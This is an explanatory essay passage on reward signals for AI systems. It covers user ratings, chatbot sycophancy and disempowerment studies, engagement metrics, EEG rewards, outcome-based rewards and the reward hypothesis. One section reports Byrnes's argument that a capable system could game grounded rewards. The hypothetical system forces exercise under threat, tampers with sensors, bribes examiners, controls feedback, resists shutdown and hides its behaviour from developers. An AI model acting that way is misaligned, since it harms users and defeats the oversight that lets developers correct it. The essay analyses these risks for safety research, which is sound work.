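That suggests people can tell a pleasant chatbot from a useful one when the question separates the two. The evidence is only two comparisons of group averages, so it doesn't show that the individuals who gave high ratings for helpfulness were the ones who fared better. Judgements of usefulness are also not always stable. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Their views of how useful, competent and close to them it was depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. A developer comparing two systems should therefore collect ratings from people who have used each for about the same time.

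### Following advice and feeling better

People may show what they think of advice by acting on it, which takes more effort than pressing a rating button. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who act on a chatbot's advice have greater well-being. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. About 95% returned two to three weeks later to report what they had done and how they were.

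In the advice group, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, where the chatbot made suggestions about hobbies, the figure was 59.5%. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% did what the chatbot suggested.

The advice brought no measurable gain over talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, well-being was slightly lower in the advice group than in the control group, perhaps because thinking about a personal problem is less pleasant than thinking about a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. Symptoms of depression or anxiety had worsened markedly in 6% to 8% of participants in each group, with no sign that the advice affected this.

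At the follow-up, the researchers also asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and their well-being had improved more. The people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies showed the same one-point difference, and their well-being had improved at least as much. A company that surveyed only people who came for advice would miss this comparison and could easily conclude that its advice worked.

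One explanation Luettgau and colleagues offer is that people who are ready to make changes in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Another is that some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since the study relied on their own reports of what they had done. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice when the chatbot had flattered them. Rewarding a chatbot when people follow its advice is therefore no safer than rewarding it when they give it a thumbs-up.

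The delayed ratings did better when the researchers compared whole groups, matching the well-being measures on which kind of conversation did more good. On average, the advice group and the hobby group found the suggestions equally valuable, and their well-being at the follow-up was also about equal. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user slightly raised well-being compared with withholding it, and people who followed this personalised advice found it slightly more valuable. The ratings would have been misleading only if someone took a high rating as proof that the advice had caused the improvement in well-being.

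The trial covered one short conversation, and the researchers filtered out replies that might be harmful. People fared about as well after a chat about gardening or football as after getting advice. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so this result doesn't mean that the advice was worthless.

### Ratings of conversations that could do harm

Trials can't ethically expose people to a chatbot that confirms their delusions, so evidence on the most worrying conversations has to come from ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their own value judgements, or leading them to act against their own values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's suspicion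 that the neighbours are spying on them, declaring that a user's partner is a narcissist, and writing every message a user sends in a courtship. A language model classified the conversations, so no researcher had to read them.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were much more common, and the risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. These figures count conversations that could lead to harm, since the researchers usually couldn't see what happened to the user afterwards.

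To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate set of 563,612 that users had rated between late 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with a moderate or severe risk in all three categories. The paper shows those shares only in a chart, but they can't exceed the 79.8% baseline by more than about 20 points.

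Ratings followed a different pattern when the conversation contained signs that the risk had become real. Approval fell well below the baseline when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then come back to say that they regretted it or that "it wasn't me". The method partly explains the low ratings, because these cases were often identified by the user's expression of regret. Approval stayed above the baseline among users who had come to believe something false. Some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief.

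These data can't show that users gave a thumbs-up because of the risky behaviour. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Someone who asks a chatbot to settle every decision may rate it generously whatever it says. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, which may have been useful in other ways, and the people who rate may be unlike those who don't. The topic of conversation is a less likely explanation, since the same pattern appeared across topics.

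Timing could also account for part of the difference. Risky conversations became more common in the rated set after May 2025, and ratings overall were also rising. The monthly figures imply that fewer than 77% of ratings were positive before April 2025 and more than 82% were from then on. Risky conversations would therefore come disproportionately from months with higher ratings, which could put their share of positive ratings a few points above the overall baseline even if users were indifferent to the risk.

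Only an experiment that assigns replies at random can rule out such explanations. Cheng and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on sycophancy, which Sharma and colleagues found to be the most common way for a conversation to distort beliefs. Participants preferred the sycophantic replies, so it is reasonable to think that users rated Claude higher at least partly because of what it said. That inference is weaker for the other two categories, where users often ask for a verdict or a script and get one.

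Ratings affect later models only if they influence the reward. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, generated up to 32 replies to each, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. Having more replies to choose from barely changed the share of selected answers that were disempowering, which should have fallen if the preference model discouraged them.

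The preference model scored these answers lower than the users' ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably protect against them. Sharma and colleagues caution that the true effect may be smaller than they measured, because the prompts were artificial and the program that judged the replies was sometimes inconsistent.

### When a rating is informative

There is also a good case for ratings. OpenAI noted, even while explaining its mistake, that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user can often tell that a chatbot misunderstood the question or gave instructions that didn't work. Developers who ignored such complaints would have to rely on their own idea of what users need and would miss many ordinary failures.

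Approval and welfare can also rise together. *Beyond Reflection* (2026) finds that in text-based counselling, affirmation from counsellors was associated with both higher ratings from clients and a larger drop in their distress. This held even for affirmation early in a session, which makes it less likely that counsellors were responding to clients who already felt better. The correlation with distress was only about 0.1, and the study was observational. Still, a developer who treated every affirming reply as sycophancy might remove something that helps people, since affirming someone who is struggling is different from telling them they were right in a quarrel when they weren't.

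Raters can consider the longer term when asked. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) recruited people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, to compare replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline without being told which came from AI. They ranked advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human replies, and by a wider margin when they judged long-term benefit instead of overall effectiveness. They scored GPT-4o higher than GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, rating GPT-5 slightly less sycophantic. These raters could notice that a reply was sycophantic and still prefer it. Nobody followed the advice, so the rankings are informed predictions about benefit.

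Ratings are most useful when people already know how things turned out. Someone who has run a piece of code or cooked a recipe can report whether it worked. After just receiving advice about a marriage, people can report whether it was clear and kind, but they can only guess whether it will help. The wording of the question also matters, because people can answer "Was this helpful?" and "Did you enjoy this?" differently, and the first seems to be the better guide to welfare. Researchers also need a comparison group to show whether the chatbot affected how people fared.

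Asking for ratings later would probably have revealed many of the messages that Claude's users regretted sending. It works less well when the conversation has changed the beliefs that users rely on to judge it. Cheng's participants left more certain that they were in the right, which gave them a reason to think well of the advice. The users who had adopted a false belief still approved of the conversation that had encouraged it, even after they had acted on the belief, sometimes with serious harm.

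## Would measuring behaviour, bodies or outcomes work better than asking?

Developers could replace ratings with measurements of what people do, what happens in their bodies, or how things turn out for them later. This is appealing because a chatbot can persuade students to approve of it without teaching them enough Spanish to pass an exam.

### Rewards from consequences

David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want learning systems to rely much more on such measurements. They object to what they call human prejudgement. In RLHF, a judge scores a reply before anyone has acted on it. An expert might approve a health assistant's advice without learning whether the patient slept better. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits performance, because a system can't learn a better strategy if its judges don't recognise it as better.

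"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes "grounded rewards", which come from the environment after the system has acted. A health assistant's reward could combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's could come from exam results. People's reports also count if they describe consequences, such as whether a cake was tasty or how bad a headache is after taking a medicine. The system would therefore still ask people for some feedback, but only after they had experienced the results.

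Their best evidence comes from mathematics. The program AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker, which accepts any valid proof, even one that looks odd to a mathematician.

The ceiling is higher where judges can recognise a success they couldn't have produced, as with the simulated robot's backflip. It is much lower for advice about a marriage, because the judge doesn't see the result. Grounded rewards would help most with such advice, but nothing can check its results the way software checks a proof.

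A single measurement would be too narrow for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton sketch a reward function that the user can steer. A neural network takes in the system's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs one number as the reward. At the lower level of learning, the system tries to increase this reward. At the upper level, it uses the user's satisfaction to adjust how the network selects and combines the measurements that produce the reward.

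Suppose a fitness assistant's reward starts as 0.8 × steps + 0.2 × sleep, where a typical change in either counts as 1. It proposes runs at dawn, which raise steps by 1 and lower sleep by 1, for a reward of 0.6. The user reports being worn out, and the upper level changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6. The same plan now scores −0.2, so the assistant learns to drop it. A few such reports can change what the assistant learns from thousands of step and sleep readings.

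### What people do

Behaviour is already the main signal on social media. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Engagement data is free to collect and covers the many users who never rate anything.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host. A guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it. The guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. Refilling the bowl might have been right if it had held salad.

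In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's view counts as the user's welfare. While the reflective self is interested, each video in a feed is worth v to it on average. Watching also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each video, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest the user would like to leave, but each video has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, which goes straight on to the next one. On average,

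session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p),

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the videos the user wants, and the second covers those the user watches after that. If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero. With q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, the user wants ten videos on average:

| Chance that a video hooks the impulsive self (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
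|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that maximises session length will raise p to about 0.83, where the user watches the most and gains nothing. Session length alone can't distinguish this from a session made equally long by better videos. If p were 0 and q rose to about 0.93, the user would also watch 15 videos, but would want all of them and gain 7.5.

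A strong pull can be good for the user, since a gripping video may also be a better one. Suppose each increase of 0.1 in p also adds 0.04 to v. Some increase in engagement then helps this user, whose net benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. Beyond that, the net benefit falls, reaching zero at about 0.9, where sessions are longest.

The operators in this model care only about users' welfare, so the failure comes from how they interpret the data and would remain even without advertising. The model may be too optimistic about quitting. Its users leave as soon as continuing to use the app would make them worse off overall, but addiction can change what people get from later use and from stopping. The model also implies that opening the app is better evidence of benefit than staying on it, because the reflective self decides whether to open it. But a return visit shows only that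 the user expects some benefit, which could be tiny.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with what people say they want. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets in mixed order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

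Overall, readers preferred the algorithm's tweets very slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75) and left readers angrier (0.37). Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so a reward based on time would have favoured the algorithm's feed even though readers liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones.

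The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, by keeping the ten tweets that each participant most wanted out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents remained about as common. Civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce among the twenty or so available. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed contained much less of it and didn't show people more from their own side.

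Asking people which tweets they want therefore corrects some of the errors that come from relying on engagement, but it still measures preference rather than welfare. Someone might be better off for reading an opponent's argument they would rather have skipped. The study also covers a single moment and did not track participants' well-being. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps over two weeks to three months.

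### The body and the brain

Bodily measurements can reveal problems that people neither act on nor mention, as diagnostic tests did in India. A medical test could detect the resigned man's illness even if he doesn't know about it or has given up on treatment. But very different states can produce the same reading. Exercise, fear and excitement all raise the heart rate, and the marathon runner three miles from the end would look unwell on most measures even though he is doing exactly what he wants.

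Brain signals might seem closer to a person's own evaluation. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. When people notice a mistake, EEG shows a characteristic response called an error-related potential. The response is involuntary, so it gives feedback without interrupting the person.

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used this response to train a simulated robot arm to carry a can past obstacles. A neural network decoder estimated the probability p that a two-second stretch of EEG contained an error response. The arm received a reward based on 1 − p, plus a reward for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. The decoder was right 70% to 90% of the time for most of the 12 people whose recordings they used, but barely better than chance for some.

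Late in training, arms that learned only from finishing and collisions succeeded in 0% of attempts. The success rate was 39% with the brain signal added and 54% with a hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path. The brain signal was noisy, but because it arrived at every step, it was far more useful than accurate feedback that almost never arrived.

In a follow-up based on recordings from 12 people, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) varied the weight α on the brain signal. The total reward was the ordinary reward plus α(0.5 − p). Success rose from 22% without the signal to 37% with α at 0.3, then fell to 14% with α at 0.5, though results varied widely between runs. The researchers think that a heavy weight amplifies the decoder's errors and makes the arm too cautious. The formula may also contribute, because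 an arm that never alarms anyone collects a small reward at every step, even if it leaves the can where it is. A weight of 0.7 had worked best in the earlier experiment, so the best weight seems to depend on the setup.

Nobody watched the simulated arm in either experiment. Instead, the researchers replayed EEG recordings from people who had watched a different robot, and neither paper explains how they matched the recordings to the simulated arm's moves. If the software played an error recording whenever the arm made a mistake, then the software determined which moves counted as mistakes. In that case, the experiments would still show that a robot can learn from a signal as noisy as EEG, but not that it can learn what a live observer thinks of it.

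An 80% accurate decoder provides about 0.28 bits about whether a person saw an error, assuming that errors and correct moves are equally common and equally easy to decode. That is three times the 0.09 bits in the illustrative thumbs-up ratings, but those bits were about welfare, and seeing a robot hit a bottle matters much less to a person than being worse off. Like approval, the response depends on expectations, so someone who expects little from a machine may not react when it fails. A flattering reply that confirms a false belief would probably not register as an error, so this signal would miss the cases in which ratings are most misleading.

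### Waiting for the outcome

Outcomes come closest to measuring whether advice helped. Silver and Sutton imagine assistants that follow a person's health or language learning for months or years, and sometimes accept a short-term loss for a later gain. A therapist who asks a patient to resist a compulsion does the same, and would score badly if judged by the patient's comfort that day.

Long delays leave a system with few results to learn from. The robot arm that learned only from finishing and collisions made almost no progress in the first experiment, where it had 150 attempts. With longer training in the follow-up, it reached 22%. A simulated arm can start again immediately, but a chatbot can't get 150 marriage outcomes from one user. Learning from many users at once would help, as long as what works for one couple also works for others.

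Outcomes are also noisy, because a new job or a bout of flu can affect someone's month more than any chatbot. Suppose one version of a chatbot raises well-being after a month by 0.05 standard deviations more than another. A trial would need about 6,300 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run that trial, but it would learn only which version did better, not which replies to which users made the difference.

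If somebody has twenty conversations in a month and feels better at the end, the improvement doesn't show which of them helped, or whether any did. People also tend to seek advice when things are going badly, and many would have recovered anyway. In the British trial of advice from GPT-4o, people who talked about hobbies improved too. A system rewarded for each user's improvement in that trial would have learned to repeat whatever it happened to say to people who were about to feel better. Assigning replies at random would correct for this, but some people would then get replies that the developer expects to be worse.

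Reinforcement learning usually deals with delay by learning to predict the return. A tutor could estimate a student's exam result after every lesson and learn from changes in the estimate, without waiting for the exam. This makes learning much faster, but the tutor is again relying on a judgement made before the result is known, this time by a machine. The estimates will be poor until enough students have taken the exam. Even a perfect estimate would cover only the student's Spanish, and not whether the student enjoyed learning it or gave up too much for it.

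### Forced exercise

Byrnes (2025) argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that grounded rewards would be dangerous in a sufficiently capable system. Suppose a user asks to become fitter, and the reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps. The system could score highly by forcing the user to do endless cardio under threat of death, while preventing anyone from switching it off. It could also attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, or drug the user to make them sleep more. A system given five years to teach someone Spanish could bribe or threaten the examiner.

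The paint shaker produces false readings, which better sensors might prevent. Forced exercise is harder to fix because every reading could be accurate, and the user's heart might really get stronger. The reward leaves out fear and the loss of freedom, and more precise instruments wouldn't change that.

Silver answered, in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, that people would object. Once a system began to cause distress, their feedback would change the combination of signals it pursued. He added that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research. In their paper, Silver and Sutton compare the process to the way people revise each other's targets when they see someone gaming those targets. They expect trial and error to correct many bad reward functions, though with "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

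Byrnes replies, much as Russell does, that a capable system could control the feedback itself, by forcing people to approve or changing them so that they show less distress. Byrnes thinks the upper level doesn't help either, because it only chooses among ways of combining measurements, and a powerful system could exploit all of them dangerously. Developers can normally switch off a misbehaving system and change its reward, but a system that can plan well enough will foresee this and hide its behaviour. Rewarding only the next hour's fitness would reduce the danger but give up the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive.

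Much of this disagreement depends on how powerful the system is. User feedback should work well for an app that can only send messages, since the user can ignore it, complain or delete it. Byrnes accepts that trial and error is a good approach for now. The argument about forced exercise applies to systems that could overpower people, and it assumes that such a system would pursue its reward, or something close to it, without caring about anyone. As Turner argued, training doesn't have to produce a system like that, but nothing in the two-level scheme prevents it. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists but that nobody has found one yet.

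A milder version of the problem can arise without such power. The upper level learns from satisfaction ratings, so it can go wrong in the ways that ratings do. When the worn-out user complained about dawn runs, the assistant was right to give steps less weight. But another user might complain because the step count keeps showing that they have hardly moved all week. If the assistant made the same correction then, it would learn to ignore the one accurate signal.

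### Three people, measured

The signals can disagree even when all of them are accurate, as they would for the smoker, the runner and the resigned man:

| Signal | Smoker | Runner | Resigned man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Keeps buying cigarettes | Keeps running | Stays in the damp room |
| Body today | Perhaps no obvious harm yet | Exhaustion and pain | Untreated illness |
| Later outcome | A higher risk of serious disease | A finished race, perhaps an injury | Probably worse health |

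Behaviour again makes all three look satisfied. Bodily measurements pick out the resigned man, but they also suggest that the runner should stop. Outcomes reveal what smoking does to health, perhaps decades after the system needed the information. None of the three signals shows that the race matters to the runner, or that the smoker has thought about the risks and accepts them, so someone still has to ask.

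Developers can use conflicts between signals to decide when to ask people directly. If someone watches more videos each night while sleeping less, a developer would learn more by asking whether they are glad of the time they spent than by collecting another hour of viewing data. Silver and Sutton's reward function could include the answer among its inputs. But it would still have to output one number, so it would have to weigh, for example, the pain of running a marathon against the value of finishing it.

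## Can one number represent what one person values?

The runner three miles from the finish must weigh his pain against the value of finishing to decide whether to keep going, but it is less clear that he puts both on a single scale. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that he could, because it holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of one reward signal. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, go further and suggest that maximising reward can account for intelligence itself. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the field's implicit assumptions and proposes relaxing it.

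The hypothesis claims that a single number can rank everything a person might want, and that this number is a sum of rewards, each given at one step for what happened at that step. Someone could accept the first claim but not the second. For example, a traveller may be sure which of two holidays was better but be unable to score each day separately, because a good last day means more after a bad first one.

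### When a number can rank a person's options

In the 1940s von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when a single number can rank gambles as well as certain outcomes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate the four conditions, or axioms, with fruit and chocolate. Take somebody who likes apples best, then bananas, then chocolate:

| Axiom | What it requires |
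|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | Preferring an apple to a banana, and a banana to chocolate, means preferring an apple to chocolate |
| Independence | Preferring an apple to a banana means preferring a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate |
| Continuity | Some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana for certain |

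There is a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble as the person does if and only if the person's preferences satisfy all four conditions.

The continuity axiom also provides a way to assign the numbers. The runner's best outcome, finishing unhurt, can be given a utility of 1, and his worst, a serious injury, a utility of 0. If he would keep running when the chance of injury is below 10% and stop when it is above, then stopping now is as good to him as a 90% chance of finishing unhurt and a 10% chance of serious injury. Stopping therefore has a utility of 0.9. The risks he is willing to take put achievement and health on one scale, even though the two have little in common.

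Experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others show that people's choices often violate these axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is different from how they behave in pursuing it. That is a good answer if people would correct their choices once somebody pointed out the inconsistency, but a weaker one if they would stand by their choices, as they might in the next two cases.

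### Absolute priorities

Suppose a woman puts her health first and considers comfort only when two options are equally good for her health. Economists call these preferences lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that numbers can't represent the preferences of someone who ranks options by health first and uses comfort only to break ties, if both vary continuously. At each level of health, an option with more comfort must get a higher number than one with less, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different levels of health can't overlap, because every option with better health outranks every option with worse health, so each gap must contain a fraction that no other gap contains. But a continuous scale has more levels of health than there are fractions,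 so no such numbering is possible.

Coarser scales avoid this problem. If health runs from 0 to 10 and comfort from 0 to 99, both in whole points, the formula 100 × health + comfort ranks all certain outcomes correctly, but it still fails for gambles. A one-in-a-million chance of an extra point of health adds only 0.0001 to the expected score, so the formula ranks it below a single point of comfort, while the woman prefers the chance of better health. Her preferences violate continuity, since no chance of better health is small enough to be exactly as good as a little comfort.

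Few people give any one value absolute priority. Most of those who say their health comes first will still risk driving across town to a good restaurant, so a large weight on health describes them better than an absolute priority. Somebody might refuse to betray a friend whatever they were offered, but even that person probably accepts some tiny risk of doing so by accident. Lexicographic preferences show that a single number can fail to represent what a person values, but not that it often does. Mathematicians can also represent these preferences fairly easily by dropping continuity and using a list of numbers, compared in order of priority.

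### Choices with no better option

The completeness axiom is more doubtful. The philosopher Joseph Raz considers a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Suppose that, after careful thought, she finds neither career better than the other. If they were equally good, an extra £1,000 a year for the lawyer would make the legal career better than music, because it would clearly be better than before. But she may well find that it still isn't better than music. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Its conclusion is that the two careers are not equally good, even though neither is better.

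Raz thinks such options are incomparable, meaning that there is no truth about how they rank. Ruth Chang thinks they can be compared, but that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". One of her arguments starts with a dreadful sculptor, who is clearly a lesser artist than Mozart. If the sculptor improved by small steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, it seems implausible that one small step could suddenly make him impossible to compare with Mozart.

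Sceptics suggest that the woman doesn't know which career is better. Someone who is very unsure which of two houses is worth more will still be unsure after learning that one has a new doorbell. Ignorance is a plausible explanation if she has never worked in either profession, but less convincing if she has tried both and knows what each would be like. Others think "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so some cases have no definite answer.

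Whichever explanation is right, a system learning from her choices has a problem. Suppose it has her choose repeatedly between pairs of careers. She picks law over music half the time and better-paid law over music half the time, but always picks better-paid law over ordinary law. In the Bradley-Terry model behind RLHF, the two 50% splits mean that both versions of law have the same score as music, and therefore the same score as each other. She would then pick better-paid law over ordinary law only half the time, so no set of scores can fit all three results.

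Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that developers usually discard comparisons a judge can't decide, even though the indecision shows where a person's concerns conflict. Their method lets a judge prefer either option, call them equal or call them incomparable. The system then learns several scores for each option, one for each concern.

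Each possible answer gets a score, which the noisy-choice formula turns into a probability. For two concerns, the score for preferring an option is its average lead across them, and the score for "incomparable" depends on how much the two leads differ. With one reasonable choice of settings, if an option leads by 4 on both concerns, a judge prefers it 94% of the time. If it leads by 4 on one and trails by 4 on the other, the judge answers "incomparable" 98% of the time. Raising the lead from 4 to 4.1 barely changes that probability, just as the extra £1,000 barely affects the choice of career.

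The method is harder to fit than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Fitting the ordinary model is a convex problem in the scores, so an algorithm cannot get stuck on a false solution. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with sensible answers for two or more concerns has this property. Such a model should treat two options as incomparable when the first is much better on one concern and much worse on another, or the reverse, but it should treat identical options, which lie halfway between those cases, as equal. Developers must also decide in advance how many concerns there are, and somebody still has to choose from the resulting set of behaviours, which involve different trade-offs.

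### When the number is a sum of rewards

Suppose a person's preferences do satisfy all four axioms, so that every possible history has a utility. It is then easy to define rewards that add up to it. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step changes the utility of everything so far:

r(step) = u(history with the step) − u(history without it).

The runner would get a large reward for crossing the finish line if he had run the whole course, and none if he had taken a taxi. A system would need a complete record of the past to calculate this reward, but standard reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action.

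Bowling and colleagues found the extra condition that Markov rewards require, which they call temporal indifference. Suppose you face an equal chance of a wonderful evening and a dull one, and one must begin with an hour in traffic. Under this condition, if you don't discount the future, you shouldn't care which one. The hour is equally unpleasant either way, and you're equally likely to sit through it. With discounting, the hour may also shrink the difference in value between the two evenings, but can't reverse it.

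They prove that preferences satisfy the four axioms and temporal indifference if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount factor γ such that

u(step, then future) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(future).

The discount factor can differ from step to step but must lie between 0 and 1. A computer can check a version of the theorem written in the proof language Lean.

Many ordinary preferences break the fifth axiom. Someone who likes variety wants meat tonight if they had fish last night, and fish if they had meat. The formula doesn't allow last night's dinner to reverse the preference between tonight's dinners. The value of keeping a promise or finishing what one has started also depends on what happened before.

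### A task that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a designer who knows which ways of behaving are acceptable can always find a Markov reward that scores them higher than all the others. A small example proves that this is not always possible.

Every morning and evening, an assistant reminds a patient to take medicine, by phone call or text. Either method is fine, but the assistant must always use the same one, because the patient misses reminders that arrive in an unexpected form. Let a and b be the rewards for a morning call and a morning text, and c and d the rewards for an evening call and an evening text.

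| Morning | Evening | Acceptable? | Reward per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | Call | Yes | a + c |
| Text | Text | Yes | b + d |
| Call | Text | No | a + d |
| Text | Call | No | b + c |

The two acceptable rows add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy scored higher than each unacceptable one, the acceptable rows would have the larger total, so no choice of rewards can produce that ranking. Rewarding calls with 1 and texts with 0, for example, gives 2 for always calling and 1 for each mixture, but 0 for always texting, which is just as acceptable as always calling. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies both morning rewards by one constant and both evening rewards by another, so the totals still match.

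The proof works because evening follows morning whatever the assistant does, and the assistant's description of the evening doesn't include how it sent the morning's reminder. Adding that fact to the description solves the problem, because the developer can then give a reward of 1 whenever a reminder uses the same method as the last one.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more. They provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

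A developer who only needs the assistant to behave acceptably could reward calls and ignore texts. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) confirm that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. They think the reward must also rank the imperfect policies a system might learn, because learning systems rarely find the best policy in a complex environment. If the assistant never learns to call every time, it should still score higher for always texting than for switching between calls and texts.

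### The compromise that no weights choose

When a person has several concerns, the usual way to get one number is to score each concern, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results. Suppose a man cares about his work and his family, and three plans for the coming year would give him (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), where the first number is his score for work and the second is his score for family. With positive weights w for work and v for family, the plans total 10w, 10v and 4w + 4v. The larger of 10w and 10v is at least 5w + 5v, so one of the extreme plans always beats the compromise. If the weights are equal, the two extreme plans tie, and even a tiny difference between the weights decides whether all work or all family scores highest.

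The man might reasonably prefer the compromise, because a year with no family life, or with no work, would be a bad one. A single number can express this preference. If he scores each plan by the lower of its two values, the plans get 0, 0 and 4. These scores can serve as utilities, and they satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The example is therefore an objection to computing the number as a weighted sum, but not to ranking a life by one number.

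The same problem arises if the number has to be a total of monthly rewards. After six months of nothing but work, time with his family matters more to him than another month at the office, so the reward for a month depends on the months before it.

The result also depends on whether a rule applies to actual outcomes or to averages. A coin flip between the two extreme plans gives (5, 5) on average, which looks better than the compromise's (4, 4). But whichever way the coin lands, the man gets a year he would hate. If he could alternate between the plans every week, the average would describe his year quite well, and he would be right to prefer alternating to the compromise.

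Skalse and Abate prove a general result about rules that apply to averages. If a rule for combining several expected returns ranks policies as some Markov reward would, it is equivalent to a weighted sum. That excludes several natural rules:

- giving one concern absolute priority over another;
- judging a policy by whichever concern does worst;
- counting how many concerns reach an acceptable level;
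- doing as well as possible on one concern while keeping another above a minimum.

Each of these fails except in trivial cases, such as when one concern always does worst. The theorem resembles one by the economist John Harsanyi about combining different people's preferences.

### Risk and what might have been

Skalse and Abate examine two other kinds of goal. They had first presented the argument under a blunter title, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*.

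Many people are cautious about risk and would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists explain this with a utility that rises more slowly as the amount grows, such as the square root of the amount. The sure option is then worth √5, or 2.24, and the gamble is worth half of √11, or 1.66. This preference is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so one number per option is still enough to rank the options.

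But adding up a Markov reward step by step can't produce that number. Under the square root, gaining 5 is worth 2.24 to someone who starts with nothing but only 1 to someone who already has 4 (√9 − √4 = 1), so the reward for a gain must depend on earlier gains. Skalse and Abate prove that, when the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all possible histories the same way can have returns that differ only by a positive factor and a constant. None of the standard formulas for risk aversion has that form. As with the reminders, adding information to the state can help. If the state includes the running total, the system can calculate what the next gain is worth.

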